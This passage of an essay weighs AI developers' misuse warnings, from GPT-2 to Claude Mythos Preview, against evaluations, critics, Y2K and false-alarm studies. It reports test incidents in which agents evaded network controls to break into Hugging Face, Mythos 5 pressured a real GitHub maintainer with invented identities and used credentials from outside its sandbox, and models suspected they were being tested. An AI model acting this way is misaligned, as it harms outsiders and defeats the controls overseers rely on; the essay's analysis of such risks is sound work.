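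Other critics doubted Anthropic's account itself. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security executive Dan Tentler said he refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "nobody else can". Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. He told Chris Murphy, an alarmed US senator, that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him.

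The attackers had used Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, so the case did not make closed models look safe. It could still support the argument LeCun feared, because Anthropic could see the misuse and ban the accounts, which no developer can do once a model's weights are public. Neither point affects whether the attacks happened as Anthropic described.

Klein himself qualified the claim of autonomy. He told CyberScoop that humans had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this had been the hardest part. A person also had to review Claude's results before it moved to the next stage. But Klein estimated that the operation would have needed about ten people without Claude.

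The figure of 80 to 90 percent therefore leaves out the preparation. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Including the time spent building the framework would make the human share of a single attack much larger, but it would matter less over many attacks because the group could reuse the framework.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose an American service whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested they might have wanted publicity. Klein based the attribution to China partly on overlaps with earlier Chinese groups and on the hackers' working hours, which ran from nine to six on weekdays with a break for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose the rest of the evidence.

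Ten months later, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, had adopted the same way of working, and that similar frameworks were free to download. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, took login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for the Russian group that had automated its phishing. Microsoft had described some of that group's methods in July. This is good evidence that the attacks took place, but weaker evidence for Anthropic's account of how much Claude contributed, since outsiders cannot read the attackers' sessions.

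### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it generally. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the partners were to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models. Commentators immediately thought of GPT-2. Mint opened its article on Mythos with the 2019 decision and Amodei's part in it, but said his warnings should not be dismissed.

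Anthropic made much stronger claims about Mythos than OpenAI had made about GPT-2. It wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Anthropic put a program and its source code on a computer without internet access and asked Mythos to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at a flaw and ran the program to check. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, and another copy then judged whether the reported flaws were real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000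 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a computer remotely.

They also compared Mythos with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model. Both models tried to write working exploits for flaws that Opus had found in one component of the Firefox browser. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. In a broader test, the team ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Mythos took full control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus did not take full control of any. Ten successes in 7,000 is a low rate, but a single success may be enough for an attacker who can run the test cheaply.

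Gary Marcus argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend. Anthropic had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every six months, and a rise from 2 exploits to 181 looks much faster than that. But the steady trend and the jump could both be real if an exploit requires many steps. If it takes ten steps and any failure ruins it, a model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time completes 0.6 percent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 35 percent. Steady improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden rise in completed attacks, which are what defenders have to worry about.

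Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes of some of their documents. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from it or find a different file that gives the same code. When Anthropic later published a document, anyone could compute its hash and confirm that the company had the document in April, although a match didn't show that the finding was important.

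### Small models and the same flaws

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the code containing them and gave it to small or cheap models. All eight detected a flaw Anthropic had highlighted in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process). A flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder. One small model worked out the whole problem, while another reported that the code was sound.

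Fort concluded that the system around a model, which chooses the code to examine and checks the answers, matters more than the model. He acknowledged that he had not tested whether small models could find the flaws in a complete program by themselves. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people who cited the study often claimed far more for it than Fort had.

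Soon after the study appeared, a reader gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only one correctly labelled the corrected code safe every time, and three never did. A flaw report is not useful to a programmer if the model gives the same report after the repair, so detection by all eight models is weaker evidence than it looks.

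*Needles and haystacks*, by the code-scanning software company Semgrep, describes a test that was closer to Anthropic's procedure, because the models had to search a whole file. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 identified the right function (a small section of a program) in seven of eight attempts, though only after naming a wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded twice, and the best open model once. When Semgrep gave the three leading commercial models only the relevant function, all of them recognised the problem. Existing models could therefore find some of the same flaws, but less reliably or with more guidance.

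A second company, Vidoc Security, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with models already on sale. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that Vidoc and AISLE disputed that people needed Mythos to get such results, but not its overall performance. AISLE later pointed out that it and Anthropic were each credited with three confirmed vulnerabilities in the same FreeBSD release cycle. This supports Fort's view that a good system can make up for a weaker model, although AISLE chose the comparison and had a product to promote.

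These studies mostly concern finding flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks worried Anthropic most. Fort also asked small models about exploiting flaws. They reasoned competently about whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable, but none found the solution Mythos had used for the hardest part of the attack. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test. The critics had thus answered Anthropic's headline claim about finding flaws better than its main reason for withholding the model. Anthropic had encouraged this focus by presenting the number of flaws first.

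Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was blunter. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities (Schneier, 2026). He also found something "fishy" in the figures and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. A reader replied that without those details Schneier could not know that Mythos was no better.

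### Outside tests, confirmed flaws and patches

Some outside evidence contradicts Schneier. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in three of ten runs, and in later testing in six of ten. With so few runs, the increase could be due to chance, but even three completions show that the model could complete a long attack. Anthropic reported in an update on the project's first weeks that the institute called it the first model to finish both of its simulated attacks. The security company XBOW found it a "significant step up over all existing models" at exploiting websites. The simulations do not show how the model would fare against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

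Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser offers evidence from ordinary use. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. In November, Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, he said, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1.

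The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a different experience. Of the five findings they received from Mythos, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and has followed Glasswing since its launch. By November, the maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl is much smaller than Firefox, so it probably had fewer flaws left to find.

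Anthropic has published running totals for open-source software on a dashboard and in a ledger of individual findings, and the two sets of totals do not match.

| 2026 | Findings by Claude models | Reported to maintainers | Patched, according to the dashboard | Fixed, according to the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | not available |
| September | 26,153 | about 2,550 | 421 | 202 |
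| November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

Openwall (2026), a computer-security site, recorded the May figures for reports and patches from the dashboard. Most of the later figures come from Garrity and VulnCheck, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals of 5,087 reports and 629 patches. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and could not reconcile the numbers.

The overall fix rate of 0.6 percent (217 of 37,966 findings) is a misleading measure of the project because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. On Anthropic's dashboard, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6 percent in May to a still low 12 percent in November. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, and says that some maintainers asked it to slow down. Its warning that models would expose flaws faster than people could repair them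 has been accurate so far, partly because its own reports added to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

A low number of patches shows that repair is slow, not that the findings were false. By May, outside security firms had checked most of a sample of 1,752 findings that Mythos rated as serious, and Anthropic had checked the rest. About 91 percent were real vulnerabilities. That rate has since risen to 94 percent, but VulnCheck doubts that it properly accounts for the 1,654 findings marked as duplicates and the 419 withdrawn. A duplicate is still a real flaw, so finding it is evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't improve security if somebody else has already reported the flaw.

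Mythos overrated the severity of its findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. In the larger sample in May, only 62 percent of the findings that Mythos had rated high or critical kept that rating after review. In September, Garrity compared cases that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. These samples differ. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

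VulnCheck attributes 442 of the vulnerabilities that received a public identification number in 2026 to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the total, and found that attackers had used only two of the 442. Few of these flaws therefore seem to have mattered to attackers, but the count does not measure what Mythos could do for an attacker who kept its findings secret.

The model's lead over others is also short-lived. In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 already public flaws, and the model found 89.6 percent. Opus 5.5, a cheaper and more widely available model, found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. A security firm reported that every other leading model it tried had missed the same one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found, so at least one of those models had caught each of the rest.

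### The release with safeguards

Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. In June it released Fable 5 to the public and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Export controls briefly interrupted both releases. Amodei later said that Anthropic had first planned to release Mythos in February and used the four-month delay to build protections, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

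Fable's safeguards detect high-risk requests, such as writing an exploit, and pass them to an older model. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. The attackers it caught had used its weaker models, so their attacks are better evidence of what criminals do with AI than of what Mythos would let them do. In October the company widened access for security professionals, and in November it made Fable block about 60 percent fewer hacking-related requests.

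### Break-ins during safety tests

The clearest evidence that AI agents can break into real systems came from accidents in tests. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them in an internal hacking evaluation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and service credentials. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without authorisation and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

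This evidence differs from everything Anthropic had published about GTG-1002 and Mythos, because the victim, Hugging Face, reported the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models. Kumari describes several similar cases that came to light over the following months.

| Model | What happened | Conditions of the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | They broke into Hugging Face | The agents got round controls that should have kept them off the internet |
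| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | It gained access to a real security company's database | A supposedly simulated exercise had a connection to the internet |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | It altered the database of a real website | An outside contractor's error gave the model internet access |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | It tried to plant harmful code in a real software project and failed | Anthropic's usual safeguards were off |

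In the last case, also from July, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When its first attempts failed, it turned to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept its changes. The institute and Anthropic examined why in a joint review published on 23 October. The institute found that the model often acknowledged that it might harm a real person but carried on. Its reasoning frequently treated real targets as part of the simulation.

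Anthropic restarted the exercise many times from one point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with between 0 and 13 percent for three other models. The comparison shows that models differ greatly in how likely they are to begin such an attack, even in identical circumstances. Because every replay started from the same situation, the 83 percent figure does not indicate how often Mythos 5 would attack an outsider in general.

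Safeguards were disabled in these cases, which affects what the cases prove. A filter that blocks hacking requests changes who can use a model's hacking ability but doesn't remove it. Tests without filters are therefore the right way to measure capability, and they show what a thief who stole the weights could do. They are poor evidence of what an ordinary Fable customer could do, and Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have flagged what Mythos 5 did.

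Faulty test set-ups let the models reach real targets, but they don't explain why the attacks succeeded. Meta's model could get onto the internet because a contractor had left the connection open, but it still had to find and use a weakness in a real website. OpenAI's agents showed more ability because they also got past the barrier around the test.

Sceptics can still question how much skill these break-ins took. Many organisations neglect passwords and patches, as the security specialist Daniel Card complained to colleagues after the GTG-1002 report, and attackers already get past them with simple scripts. A break-in at one such company is weak evidence that a model could break into a better-defended one. The attack on Hugging Face also involved hundreds of copies of an advanced model, which most criminals would struggle to pay for. And in all four cases the models were working on hacking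 exercises. An agent that attacks the wrong target during an exercise is dangerous, but its behaviour there does not show that it would attack anyone during ordinary work, such as doing a company's accounts.

Later models have behaved better in tests. Anthropic ran several of them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely to voice suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

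### GPT-2 and Mythos compared

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the present model | People might misuse it, and OpenAI was unsure how much | It had already found thousands of serious flaws in important software |
| Test of the harmful task itself | None published | Counts of working exploits against real programs |
| Comparison with existing tools | None for misuse | Large gains over Anthropic's previous model, and flaws that years of testing had missed |
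| Material for outsiders to check | A small version of the model and hundreds of raw samples | A few patched flaws in detail, and hashes of others |
| Early access | Some journalists, and later four research partners | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| What followed | Nine months without strong evidence of misuse, then publication of the weights | Hundreds of patches, then a public version with safeguards and unpublished weights |

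The most important difference is that an exploit either works or fails. Readers had to judge whether GPT-2's articles were convincing, and even convincing articles might not change anyone's mind. When Mythos takes control of a program, a computer can confirm it, and an attacker could use the same exploit directly. Anthropic could therefore measure something close to the harm it feared, while OpenAI measured how well GPT-2 predicted words and had to guess what harm it might do.

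Anthropic also had a better answer to Delip Rao's question about GPT-2, which was whether the model removes an obstacle that was holding attackers back. Propagandists already had plenty of text, but few people can find and exploit a flaw that experts have missed for 27 years. However, the attackers in Anthropic's reports often got in with stolen passwords and phishing, so new exploits would change less for them.

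GPT-2 was easier to check than Mythos in one respect, because anyone could run the small version from the first day and the full version by November 2019. Researchers who wanted to test Anthropic's claims about Mythos in April 2026 had to work with other models, as Fort and Semgrep did, or wait for patches. The confirmed flaws and Mozilla's fixes later supported the claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but not the model's own severity ratings or the impression that only Mythos could find such flaws.

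Neither announcement included a measurement of how much the model would help a beginner, and OpenAI offered no evidence on this. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos in the evening for a serious exploit and had a complete, working one the next morning. But people who build AI systems for a living are not typical beginners, and nobody gave the same task to a similar group without Mythos.

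## What the absence of harm says about a warning

People who cite GPT-2 against newer warnings usually argue that OpenAI's alarm was scaremongering because nothing terrible followed. This argument holds only if a real danger would have caused noticeable harm by now, which depends on how much time has passed, who could use the model, which precautions were in force and how closely anyone was looking.

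### Four explanations of silence

Suppose that somebody warns of a harm and nobody later reports it. There are four possible explanations, and each one predicts different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| There was no danger | People who took no precautions also came to no harm, long after the harm was due |
| The danger was real but further off than expected | Measurements show the ability still growing towards the harmful level |
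| Precautions worked | Protected people did better than similar unprotected people, or records show faults and attacks that somebody stopped |
| The harm happened unseen | Cases turn up when investigators look harder |

Only the first explanation makes the warning a false alarm. More than one can be true at once. For example, a text generator might produce some spam that nobody traces to it, while the propaganda campaigns that people feared never happen.

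Someone defending a failed warning can choose from three excuses and switch to another whenever one no longer holds up. A forecaster who expects precautions to work can guard against this by predicting harm in places that don't take precautions.

### How far silence should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. A person starts with how probable a claim seemed beforehand, then compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The belief should hardly change if the evidence is about equally likely either way, but it should fall a long way if the evidence is much less likely when the claim is true.

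Suppose someone thinks a newly published model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 harmless. Attackers need time to learn a new tool, so suppose that 90 percent of the dangerous models, or 270, would still have no reported harm after nine months. Suppose also that people wrongly blame 1 percent of the harmless models for some harm, which leaves 693 with none reported. Of the 963 models with no reported harm, 270 are dangerous, or 28 percent, so nine months without reported harm should lower the person's estimate by only two percentage points.

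If enough time has passed that only 10 percent of the dangerous models still have a clean record, with no visible harm, there are 30 of these alongside the same 693 harmless ones. The probability that a model with a clean record is dangerous then falls to 4 percent.

Even when the absence of harm is weak evidence, it accumulates over time. If each further nine months had the same chances of harm as the first, regardless of what had happened before, nine such periods without harm (almost seven years) would lower the belief from 30 percent to 15.

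"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore true only when nobody could have expected to find the evidence. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a paper on precaution in research and policy, argues something similar about the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether one thing causes another: meeting a criterion strengthens the case for an effect, but failing one does not strengthen the case against it. But by Bayes' rule, if finding a sign would raise our confidence in an effect, then looking for it and not finding it must lower our confidence at least slightly.

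Sceptics have applied the same rule to much larger dangers than GPT-2. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the absence of recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment (AI that schemes against the people who built it) over 60 years "demands a Bayesian update" towards scepticism about near-term catastrophe. The direction of the update is right, but most of those 60 years are very weak evidence. Nobody who feared superintelligence expected it from the computers of 1975, so the absence of these dangers then was almost certain whether or not the fear was justified.

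Anyone who lowered their estimate of the risk because AI was not speeding up AI research should now raise it somewhat, because METR has since estimated a speed-up at Anthropic. That speed-up falls well short of runaway self-improvement.

### GPT-2's clean record

The public could not use the full GPT-2 for most of 2019. It would almost certainly have gone without misuse between February and November however dangerous it was, so the lack of misuse is almost no evidence about its danger. The lack of misuse is slightly better evidence about the smaller versions that people could download, though OpenAI could not see what state-backed groups were doing with them.

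The years since November 2019 are much better evidence, because anyone could run the full GPT-2 model without filters or supervision. Some people have probably misused it unnoticed. But a campaign large enough to justify keeping the model secret would have left victims or thousands of similar posts. The serious cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have documented involve far more capable models. This counts heavily against the claim that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

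The later part of the seven years is weaker evidence, because better text generators soon replaced GPT-2. By the time ChatGPT arrived, three years after GPT-2's full release, a propagandist had little reason to use the older program. The absence of reported harm since then mostly shows that nobody needed GPT-2, so the informative period is closer to three years than seven, which is still four times as long as the staged release.

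The absence of serious harm from GPT-2 is little evidence against the claim that later models would be dangerous, because a weak early model would probably cause none either way. For example, GPT-2 might have had a 97 percent chance of causing no serious harm if later models become dangerous, and a 99 percent chance if they do not. In that case, seeing no serious harm from GPT-2 would lower a 30 percent estimate that later models will be dangerous by less than half a percentage point.

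GPT-2's record would be a better guide to later models if it showed why no harm came. Propagandists may have ignored GPT-2 because they could not find an audience, which a better model would not change, or because its text needed too much editing, which a better model would fix. The absence of harm is consistent with both explanations, so the later evidence on propaganda, phishing and hacking is more useful.

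### The Year 2000 problem

Acting on a warning may remove the evidence that it was needed. If programmers repair a fault in time, the computers keep working, just as they would have without the fault. In arguments about warnings, people often call this the prevention paradox, though the term has another meaning in epidemiology. The best-known example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K.

Many older programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so in 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. People first worried about large business computers and then about lifts, vehicles and air navigation. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) gives estimates of A$12 billion spent on the problem in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts British spending at about £20 billion over three years.

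Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. According to Quiggin, the worst failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. Some problems elsewhere were more serious. Computer Weekly mentions satellites that stopped working for hours, and argues that such failures would have been big news in any other week. Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, reports major problems in the Gambia and takes them as proof that the bug was real.

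John Koskinen, who coordinated the American Y2K repairs, said afterwards that the world as people knew it would have ended without the last two years of work. Quiggin, an economist who was sceptical before the date change, thinks most of the money was wasted. The United States had few problems at New Year, which fits both views, so the useful evidence comes from places that had prepared little.

Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Months before the deadline, its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort considered even those repairs inadequate. People in Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. Taskforce 2000, a British private-sector body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks, and the American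 and Australian governments planned to withdraw most embassy staff from some places. None of these countries suffered the predicted breakdown. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare also reopened in January with few problems.

The travel warnings matter because people issued them before anyone knew the result. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that by late 1999 the dominant view was that large organisations in English-speaking countries had fixed the problem, but that the results elsewhere would be dire. People who believed the repairs had worked had thus made a prediction that would test whether precautions explained the lack of serious failures, and that prediction was wrong.

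Defenders of the Y2K spending have offered two explanations for why countries that prepared little also had little trouble. The first is that those countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, and he adds that the bug should have been worst where people still ran old machines and old code. The second, which The Conversation defends, is that software makers distributed fixes worldwide, so the countries that prepared also protected those that did not. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have waited for the fixes too. He also points out that officials had justified the spending by stressing the need to check huge numbers of individual devices, and foreign software fixes could not have done that for Italy.

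The Conversation's explanation is plausible for widely sold programs, where one repair reaches every customer. It does not explain why lifts and factory equipment that nobody had checked kept working. It may therefore justify the spending on shared software but not most of the device-by-device checks. Italy is also an imperfect comparison, because it repaired some critical systems.

Some evidence was available before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new dates early. The consultancy Gartner Group had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system reportedly failed in 1999, and Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was therefore also zero. This inference is slightly too strong, because repairs had already protected some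 of these organisations and because, when only a few failures are expected, none may occur by chance. But forecasters had predicted widespread breakdowns, so the absence of reported critical failures in 1999 should have made them less confident.

The Y2K bug had also caused harm that the public almost never heard about. In surveys before the New Year, more than 70 percent of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. Some people saw this as a sign of how common the bug was. The official American council on Y2K believed it also showed that companies could fix most Y2K problems without inconveniencing anybody. Quiggin took the council's view as support for his preferred policy of fixing most systems only after they failed. These conclusions are compatible, because the bug was common and usually cheap to repair after a failure.

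So the Y2K warning was partly true, and the prevention paradox is a valid defence of only part of it. Quiggin complains that neither the American nor the Australian government properly compared costs with benefits afterwards. Australia's final report on its programme was only 17 pages long.

### Whether prevention explains GPT-2's record

Defenders of the warning about GPT-2 could say that little went wrong because OpenAI was careful. That explanation works only if, throughout the period in which little harm was reported, OpenAI's precaution kept the model from people who would have misused it. The precaution did not keep the model from them for long.

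Students rebuilt GPT-2 within months. Solaiman and colleagues report that Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich replicated it and planned to publish his model, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway. OpenAI then published the weights itself. If withholding them had been preventing widespread abuse, that abuse should have followed their release.

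The delay may also have helped by giving researchers time to build detectors and readers time to become more suspicious, but the detectors were too inaccurate to use alone, and OpenAI had no measurements showing that readers had become more suspicious. The announcement probably influenced other developers. The team behind Grover, a text generator from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, also released its model in steps, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. This is evidence that OpenAI started a practice of caution, but it does not show that the caution prevented any harm.

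Prevention is a more plausible explanation for the lack of recorded harm from recent models that run only on a company's own computers. Their filters stay in place, and the company can count the requests it blocks and the accounts it bans. Open-weight models can serve as a comparison, as Italy did in the Y2K dispute. If an open model of similar ability circulates for years without filters and causes no more harm, the company's filters probably weren't preventing much harm.

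### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Knowing how often warnings turn out to be false helps us judge how probable a danger was before a period without harm began. The most systematic attempt to find this out concerns health and the environment. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, examines the common complaint that regulators overreact. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that authorities may act on a suspected danger before the science is certain. The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a 2007 article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner.

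They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from four works. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies or, where none existed, by national agencies or individual researchers. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if an authority had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the risk did not exist.

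| Category | Cases | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was evidence of a hazard and of people or nature being exposed to it |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm but no authority acted |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one harm and ignored others |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another |
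| False positive | 4 | The case met both conditions |

The four false positives were a feared return of a maize disease in 1971, the labelling of the sweetener saccharin as a cause of cancer in animals, American reluctance to allow irradiated food, and the swine flu programme of 1976. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Health workers had vaccinated about 40 million of 200 million Americans when the government suspended the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. The virus did not reappear anywhere that winter.

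The absence of an epidemic was strong evidence that the 1976 swine flu warning was wrong. The warning was about the next flu season, and the vaccination campaign left four-fifths of Americans and nearly everyone abroad unprotected, so neither delay nor prevention could explain why no epidemic came. Although the warning was a false alarm, Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate may have been reasonable given what scientists knew at the time.

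They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Louis Anthony Cox, a specialist in risk analysis, disputed the basis for this when the original article appeared. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he praised the idea of checking the record but argued that the article called many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said it sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, for example, or a reported statistical association as a known cause. He wrote that researchers using such criteria could miss false positives even if there were many.

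The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, objected to the definition in an article on Cambridge Network. It said that "high confidence" was a subjective judgement and that a scare could not count as a false positive unless a regulator had acted. The definition therefore excludes the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism. Large studies found no link, and vaccination rates in Britain fell while people believed in one. Hansen and Tickner list the fear as an unregulated alarm because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine. This makes sense in a study of regulation, but someone asking how often warnings are false would count MMR. The warning about GPT-2 could not be a false positive under this definition either, because OpenAI withheld the model voluntarily.

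The share of false alarms therefore depends on what one counts. False alarms make up 5 percent of all 88 cases, but 12.5 percent of the 32 that were either real risks or false positives. A very sceptical reader who also counted every undecided case and every unregulated alarm as false would reach 53 percent. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

None of these figures measures how often warnings in general are false alarms, because the list contains only cases that critics had already attacked. The review's best-supported finding is only that critics had dismissed some true warnings, including those about the ozone layer and global warming.

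### Which warnings are comparable

People on both sides tend to choose examples by how they turned out. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, from 2001, contained only warnings that people had wrongly ignored, such as those about asbestos. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Critics of regulation filled their books with scares they believed had come to nothing. In the argument over AI, sceptics can cite Y2K and GPT-2, while defenders of the warnings can cite asbestos or the physicists who doubted nuclear chain reactions. Such examples show that both kinds of error happen, but not how often.

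Anyone estimating how often warnings prove right has to choose the kind of warning before looking at the outcomes. Health and environmental warnings are a doubtful comparison for AI warnings because of who issued them. Outsiders usually raised the alarm, and Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited scientists to dispute the hazards of their own products. *Late lessons from early warnings* also attributes missed dangers partly to decision-makers' preference for short-term economic and political considerations. A warning that became prominent despite such resistance had often survived considerable scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, warned about their own models and controlled much of the evidence.

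Y2K is a closer comparison in one respect, since many of the people who gave the warning knew the technology and some of them earned money from it. But the Y2K fault did not change, it had a known date, and nobody was trying to make it worse. Language models keep improving, and attackers learn how to use them. We may therefore learn little about a growing capability from a few years without harm, even though a few uneventful days in January 2000 could settle most of the Y2K question.

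The closest comparison would be with all the specific warnings that AI developers have given about misuse of their own models. There are few of these, and for biological weapons the outcome is still unknown. The GPT-2 warning would count as one case, however often people cite it. The Mythos Preview warning would be another, and outsiders have confirmed many of the flaws that model found.

The choice matters because it sets the starting probability in Bayes' rule. The risk was real in 28 of Hansen and Tickner's 32 decided cases, so someone who used those cases as a guide would start with an 88 percent probability that a risk is real. The weak silence in the earlier example would lower that to 86 percent, and the strong silence would lower it to 41 percent. Someone who started at 30 percent would be at 28 percent after the weak silence and 4 percent after the strong one.

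## How much evidence a warning needs

A 4 percent chance that a model is dangerous may still be worth acting on, depending on how bad the harm would be, how much of it a precaution would prevent, and what drawbacks the precaution has. Most people insure their homes against fire although they never expect to make a claim. Similarly, someone can be right to warn of a harm they think will probably never happen.

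### The break-even probability

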